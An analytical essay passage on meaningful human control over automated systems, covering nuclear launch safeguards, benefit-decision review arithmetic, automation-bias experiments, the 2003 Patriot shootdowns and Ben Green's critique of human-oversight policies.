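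Holding a leader responsible after a nuclear war may mean little, so she has to feel that responsibility before she orders a launch. She should personally state what she believes has happened and why she is ordering the launch, and someone should record it. This would take less than a minute, and an adviser who was listening might notice that all her reasons came from one source.

Finally, the default should be no launch. If the leader is silent or out of reach, or if the sensors or the two officials disagree, no missile should be launched until someone with authority orders it. The original design of Perimeter had the opposite default. A state that fears losing all its leaders will dislike this rule, though it can lessen the rule's effect by naming successors who could order a launch.

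If states applied the checklist strictly, they would have to give up launch on warning. They are more likely to accept separate sensors and a no-launch default, which would not require the United States or Russia to give up any weapons.

### Whether anyone could enforce the phrase

Liu and Xu report that the United States has criticised meaningful human control as subjective and ambiguous, and that no definition is generally accepted. They describe the concept as more a philosophy of control than a specific theory that people can act on. An officer can't obey a rule without knowing what it requires, and a government can claim to follow almost any version of a vague one.

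Domestic courts routinely apply vague standards, such as reasonable care. The Amsterdam court looked at what Uber could prove about its reviewers' work and found that they had contributed little, without needing a full definition of human involvement. Legislators can also make the standard more exact over time. British ministers, for example, could set caseload limits in regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

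The objection is much more persuasive for international agreements on weapons. No court will examine a missile crew's records, and Türkiye's statement shows that a government may think it has accepted very little. The UN experts also reached consensus partly by removing words that would have made the phrase more exact. Their July draft had required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross had called predictability and reliability essential to meaningful control.

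Rules with numbers are easier to check than a general standard. A labour inspector can count files per official, and an auditor can find out whether two sensors use the same computer. But an official can comply with a 15-minute review rule by letting the time pass and then clicking "confirm". A law therefore needs the numbers as a minimum and the general standard for cases in which someone meets the numbers without really deciding.

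### Control before the final decision

Some critics think it is a mistake to focus on the last person in the chain. The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof argued in 2019 that control over air strikes is spread across a long planning process. A pilot may drop a satellite-guided bomb through cloud without seeing the target, because planners have studied it and lawyers have approved it. Asking whether the pilot had meaningful control would miss most of the human judgment in the strike.

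Buyers and designers make some of the most important choices even earlier. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a March 2026 event that treats procurement as the stage when buyers specify how people and machines will interact. If a ministry orders a warning system that displays only a single probability, its officers can't see the separate sensor readings, however well trained they are. For similar reasons, the ICRC wanted states to test autonomous weapons in realistic and variable conditions.

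For housing benefit, the critics are largely right. Matching people by name and birth date alone probably caused more errors than a careful official could catch, and adding a tax number could have prevented most of them. A city with a limited budget should usually fix the program before it hires more people to check the output. But the program's designer can't know that this tenant has never worked in a bakery, so the tenant still needs someone who will listen to her.

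The planners of an air strike study a particular target shortly before the attack, whereas those who set the threshold for an automatic nuclear launch don't know the circumstances in which it will be reached. They can choose good sensors and forbid software from drafting options that nobody checks, which may do more to prevent a mistaken war than the president's final six minutes to decide. But they can't judge in advance whether an attack will really be under way when the threshold is reached.

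The UN report is weak on human control both before and during a weapon's use. Human Rights Watch notes that the final text no longer refers to design and development, when people exercise much of the earlier control. Türkiye's reading also limits how much control people must exercise once a weapon is in use. If other governments adopt it, they could endorse human control without accepting a clear duty at either stage.

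## Whether human oversight works in practice

Suppose a benefits office uses software to make 10,000 adverse decisions a year, 10% of them wrong, and an official reviews every one. If she catches 30% of the 1,000 wrong decisions and mistakenly overturns 2% of the 9,000 correct ones, she removes 300 errors and adds 180, which leaves 880. A slightly worse reviewer, who catches 20% and mistakenly overturns 3%, removes 200 errors and adds 270, which leaves 1,070, more than the 1,000 there would have been without any review.

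In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

error rate × catch rate > (1 − error rate) × wrongful overturn rate

The better reviewer corrects an error in 3% of all decisions and introduces one in 1.8%, which reduces the total number of errors. The other corrects an error in 2% and introduces one in 2.7%, which increases the total. As the software improves, it becomes harder for a reviewer to reduce errors overall. If only 1% of the software's decisions were wrong, even the better reviewer would remove 30 errors and add 198 in every 10,000 decisions. To reduce the total, she would have to overturn fewer than about 0.3% of the correct decisions.

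The formula gives all errors equal weight. If a wrongful refusal does five times as much harm as a wrongful payment, the worse reviewer is also worth having, because the 200 wrongful refusals she corrects would do as much harm as 1,000 wrongful payments, the kind of error she adds.

An office that reviews only appeals corrects far fewer errors. Suppose that 5% of people appeal, and that people with a good case are no more likely to appeal than others. The better reviewer then sees 50 wrong decisions and 450 correct ones, corrects 15 errors and introduces nine, which reduces the total from 1,000 to 994. A perfect reviewer would reduce it to 950. If 200 of the 500 appeals came from people the software had wrongly refused, a perfect reviewer would still leave 800 errors.

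### Flight simulators

Psychologists have studied for decades how well people catch a machine's mistakes. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail.

Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick while watching several gauges and a map. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and map never did. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six, and it also gave six wrong instructions.

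Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. (The report's discussion implies an average of 2.1 for the first group.) Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. On average they rejected about a third of the wrong instructions, so they were about as good at catching errors as the better reviewer in the benefits office.

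The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An airline might accept more errors on unannounced events in return for fewer errors overall if all the events mattered equally, but not if the unannounced ones were engine fires.

In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Adding a second crew member, ordering students to verify every instruction, and displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no significant difference to either kind of error. Only teaching students about automation bias helped. Students taught about it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

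The second student in each pair also had to do multiplication, so a colleague with nothing else to do might have helped more. But Skitka mentions a parallel study in which two-person crews of pilots had the same problem, which is reason to doubt that a second person helps much if both look at the same screen. The EU AI Act has a stricter rule for biometric matches, generally requiring two people to confirm a match separately.

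### Identifying aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a military task and a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received a recommendation, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

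Participants changed 23% of their answers. After advice from the AI, the estimated probability of changing an answer was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those who knew somewhat more, and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

This is weak evidence of automation bias, because people also change their answers when good advice corrects a mistake. The participants were also poor at the task, correctly identifying an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, hardly better than tossing a coin. A person who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice, especially from a tool that the researchers describe as extensively tested.

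In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their mistakes with those of 702 young, university-educated civilians from the earlier survey. In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. In a statistical model limited to trials in which the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18%.

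The cadets were better at recognising the aircraft, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the civilians, but the difference in following bad advice remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Kahn and colleagues think military training helped but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets took the survey three years after the civilians and had chosen a military career, so they may have differed in other ways.

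Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, according to the paper. This figure probably exaggerates their distrust of the AI. The comparison includes about as many trials as there were easier trials with AI advice in total, so it seems to count people who kept an answer the AI had just confirmed as rejecting its advice.

### Officials and risk scores

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether people follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert who gives the same advice. They found no evidence that people do in three Dutch experiments, two with 605 and 904 members of the public and one with 1,345 civil servants. In the second experiment, people followed advice more often when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the human expert. The civil servants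 did not show this pattern. They took part soon after the childcare benefits affair, which the researchers suggest had made them more alert to discrimination.

The result is less reassuring than it sounds, because an official who trusts software and human experts equally may still fail to notice when either is wrong.

A risk score can also influence people who don't simply follow it. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Ben Green and Yiling Chen had 2,140 members of the public make simulated decisions about bail and government home-improvement loans. Participants who saw a risk score gave risk more weight in their decisions. This increased the racial gap in detention by 1.9% in the bail cases and reduced the aid granted by 8.3% in the loan cases. These effects are fairly small, but counting how often participants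 disagreed with the score would not have revealed them.

The best evidence that officials can catch errors comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software estimates the risk to children whom callers report. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a period when a technical fault caused the software to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could check the score against other information. Students in the flight simulator also had independent information, but only seconds to use it.

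### Explanations, training and time

Large language models explain their advice in fluent prose, which could make mistakes easier or harder to notice. In the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half of them received advice that the researchers had altered to include errors in three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others.

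All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, so training did not prevent the problem. The trial can't show whether training reduced it, because it had no untrained group. Skitka's second experiment had a comparison group, and training there reduced how often people followed wrong instructions but not how often they missed events.

In his 2022 article on human oversight, Green reviews experiments in which explanations did not improve people's use of algorithmic predictions, and sometimes made people trust wrong ones more. In one experiment, people trusted advice more when it came with an explanation, even though the explanation had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. These experiments predate current language models, and most concern predictions. Explanations may be more useful when the reviewer can check them. For example, if the explanation for a decision about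 a tenant names a bakery, the reviewer can call the bakery.

Studies cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* suggest that people rely more on software when they are short of time or the task is complicated. But reviewers who are given more time won't necessarily use it well. Green considers it more promising to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the software's suggestion, which improved results in some experiments.

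### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system shows what can go wrong when soldiers supervise an automated weapon. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado on 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, and killed both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, friendly-fire incidents made up 18% of the system's engagements in the campaign.

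According to Energy Daily, the British inquiry found several causes for the loss of the Tornado. The software misclassified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. It used generic criteria for recognising such missiles and had no data specific to Iraq, where the threat was unlikely because no enemy aircraft were flying. One of the Tornado's identification signals failed. The aircraft should also have been sending a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used, but the battery did not have the codes to read it.

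The soldiers on duty were badly prepared to notice the mistake. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed the system's performance and found that operation was "largely automatic" and that operators "were trained to trust the system's software" (quoted in MIT Technology Review). The panel thought heavy missile attacks would require such a design, but these crews were working beneath many friendly aircraft. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything in the air had "atrophied".

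According to SpaceNews, the panel concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that soldiers should have had a greater role in choosing targets. It also blamed poor identification equipment and the failure to combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. These problems would have limited even a crew that examined every target, and they were not new. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the panel as calling the deficiency "not exactly a surprise" and wondering why it had never led to a robust fix.

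The crews thus lacked at least two items on the checklist for control, namely information and competence, because of decisions other people had made years earlier. Giving them more authority to hold fire would have helped only if they had a reason to doubt the software. Crews can also be wrong to doubt it. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

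### Green's case against oversight policies

Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that they share two flaws.

One problem Green identifies is that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them. Besides the experiments, he cites evidence from courts and police forces. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and treated Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same risk score. Police in London thought matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they actually were. Green adds that governments usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the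 same staff to check its predictions, which can be harder than making the predictions themselves.

The policies' other flaw is that they make bad systems seem safe and shift blame to the people who oversee them. An agency can praise the algorithm to justify adopting it, then blame the human overseer when something goes wrong. In Detroit, for example, police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators and disciplined two officers. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the people who sold and adopted the system most responsible.

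He makes a similar point about *Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin court let judges consider a secret risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence. The score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so judges don't need it if it may only support sentences they would have imposed anyway.

Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm before adopting it. An agency would first have to show in writing that the use does not cross a red line, such as those many campaigners propose for police facial recognition. It would then consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Trustworthy software could make most decisions that need little discretion. If a decision needs much discretion and the software is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In the remaining cases, people should decide, and the agency could give them the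 software's advice only if tests show that it improves their decisions.

Any agency that proposes human oversight would also have to test it. Green suggests testing volunteers in a laboratory first, then the officials who would do the work, and monitoring those officials once the system is in use. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. One of his models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where since 2018 departments have needed the city council's permission to use surveillance technology.

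His account of the evidence is open to some objections. In the Allegheny study, which he cites, experienced staff with their own information did catch errors. Much of his evidence also concerns predictions, but a benefits reviewer can settle many disputes about past wages by checking a document. And a judge who departs from a score may be pursuing an aim that the score leaves out.

Another reply is that people in the loop can do more than catch errors. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a human may also be there to justify a decision, protect someone's dignity or slow the process down. A reviewer who changes few outcomes could still give the tenant reasons and a hearing. That answers part of Green's first objection but not his second, because the agency could still use the reviewer to deflect criticism of a bad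 system.

In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux proposes designing institutions on the assumption that human overseers will sometimes fail. His proposal is compatible with Green's plan and may be easier to combine with existing law, since the EU AI Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

The weakest part of Green's proposal is that, until an agency has proved its case, officials keep deciding without the software and nobody has to test how well they do it. The bail study suggests that this could keep many people in jail unnecessarily. An agency should therefore test its existing procedure the same way as the new one. With that change, the demand for proof seems right, because the opening calculation shows that a small difference in a reviewer's skill can make her work harmful.

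### Which findings apply to a nuclear decision

By this formula, even a very poor human check on missile warnings would lead to fewer errors than automatic launch. In the earlier example of a single good sensor, about 99% of alarms were false. Suppose a leader rejects only 30% of false alarms and also rejects half of the real ones. Out of 10,000 alarms, she would prevent 2,970 mistaken launches and fail to respond at once to 50 real attacks, so total errors would fall from 9,900 to 6,980.

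But it would still not be good enough. The sensor gave a false alarm about once in 27 years. If the leader stopped 30% of the launches that would follow, a mistaken launch would still happen about once in 39 years. If she stopped 99%, it would happen about once in 2,700 years. A benefits office can judge review by whether it improves on the software alone, but a nuclear-armed state needs a check that almost never fails.

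Several findings about human error probably apply to nuclear warning. Officers who rely on software to announce launches may watch the raw sensor data less closely, as the students in Skitka's study neglected their gauges. A second officer adds little protection if both get their information from the same screen. Crews trained for one kind of attack may misread something else, as the Patriot crews did.

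The rates in the experiments don't carry over to nuclear warning. Students encountered a dozen seeded errors in about an hour and had nothing at stake, while a duty officer may face one serious false alarm in a career. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rose, and Petrov doubted his new warning system. But the deadline pushes officers toward relying on the software. Distrust of software would also be dangerous if the software was a frightened leader's only evidence that no attack was under way.

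The cadets' results are encouraging for officers, who can train for years, but presidents come to office with little or no practice. Presidents also can't learn from experience the way a benefits office can, by finding out which of its decisions were wrong.

### What an office or a command could measure

Override rates are the easiest measure to collect, but they can be very misleading. Suppose two reviewers each overturn 500 of the 10,000 decisions in the opening example. One overturns 400 wrong decisions and 100 correct ones, leaving 700 errors. The other picks at random and overturns 50 wrong decisions and 450 correct ones, leaving 1,400 errors. A rate close to zero is a warning sign if the software is known to make many mistakes, but a higher rate is only weak evidence that reviewers are correcting them.

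The office can tell the two reviewers apart by seeding their work with invented files whose right answers it knows. Airports do something similar when software inserts images of weapons into luggage X-rays. The invented files must include correct decisions as well as wrong ones, because otherwise a reviewer could score perfectly by overturning everything. The office also has to remove them before they affect a real person or payment.

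Seeding errors to test reviewers takes more files than managers might expect. If a reviewer catches 12 of 40 seeded errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be from 18% to 45%. It takes well over a thousand correct files to tell whether she wrongly overturns 2% or 3% of them. An office should therefore usually pool the results of many reviewers, which also makes it harder to use the test to blame one of them. Seeding too many errors will make reviewers more alert than they are on an ordinary day.

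The formula also requires the software's own error rate. An office can estimate it by having experienced officials decide a random sample of cases without seeing the software's output. Very short review times can reveal token review, but long ones are weak evidence of careful review, because an official may have a file open while doing other work.

The office should repeat these tests because people may come to trust software more, or less, after months of use. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) classifies experiments partly by whether they measured such changes. It also records whether researchers randomised by decision or by decision-maker. The difference matters because an official who sees the software's advice on half her cases may carry habits from those cases to the others.

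For nuclear command, the closest equivalent to a seeded error is an exercise with a false warning. Showing that mistaken launches are rare would take about 300 exercises, more than any president will take part in, and participants who know that a warning is an exercise may behave differently. But a few exercises can expose particular weaknesses. Observers could record how long participants take to ask whether the sensors share a computer, whether anyone proposes waiting, and whether an officer who doubts the warning gets to speak to the president.
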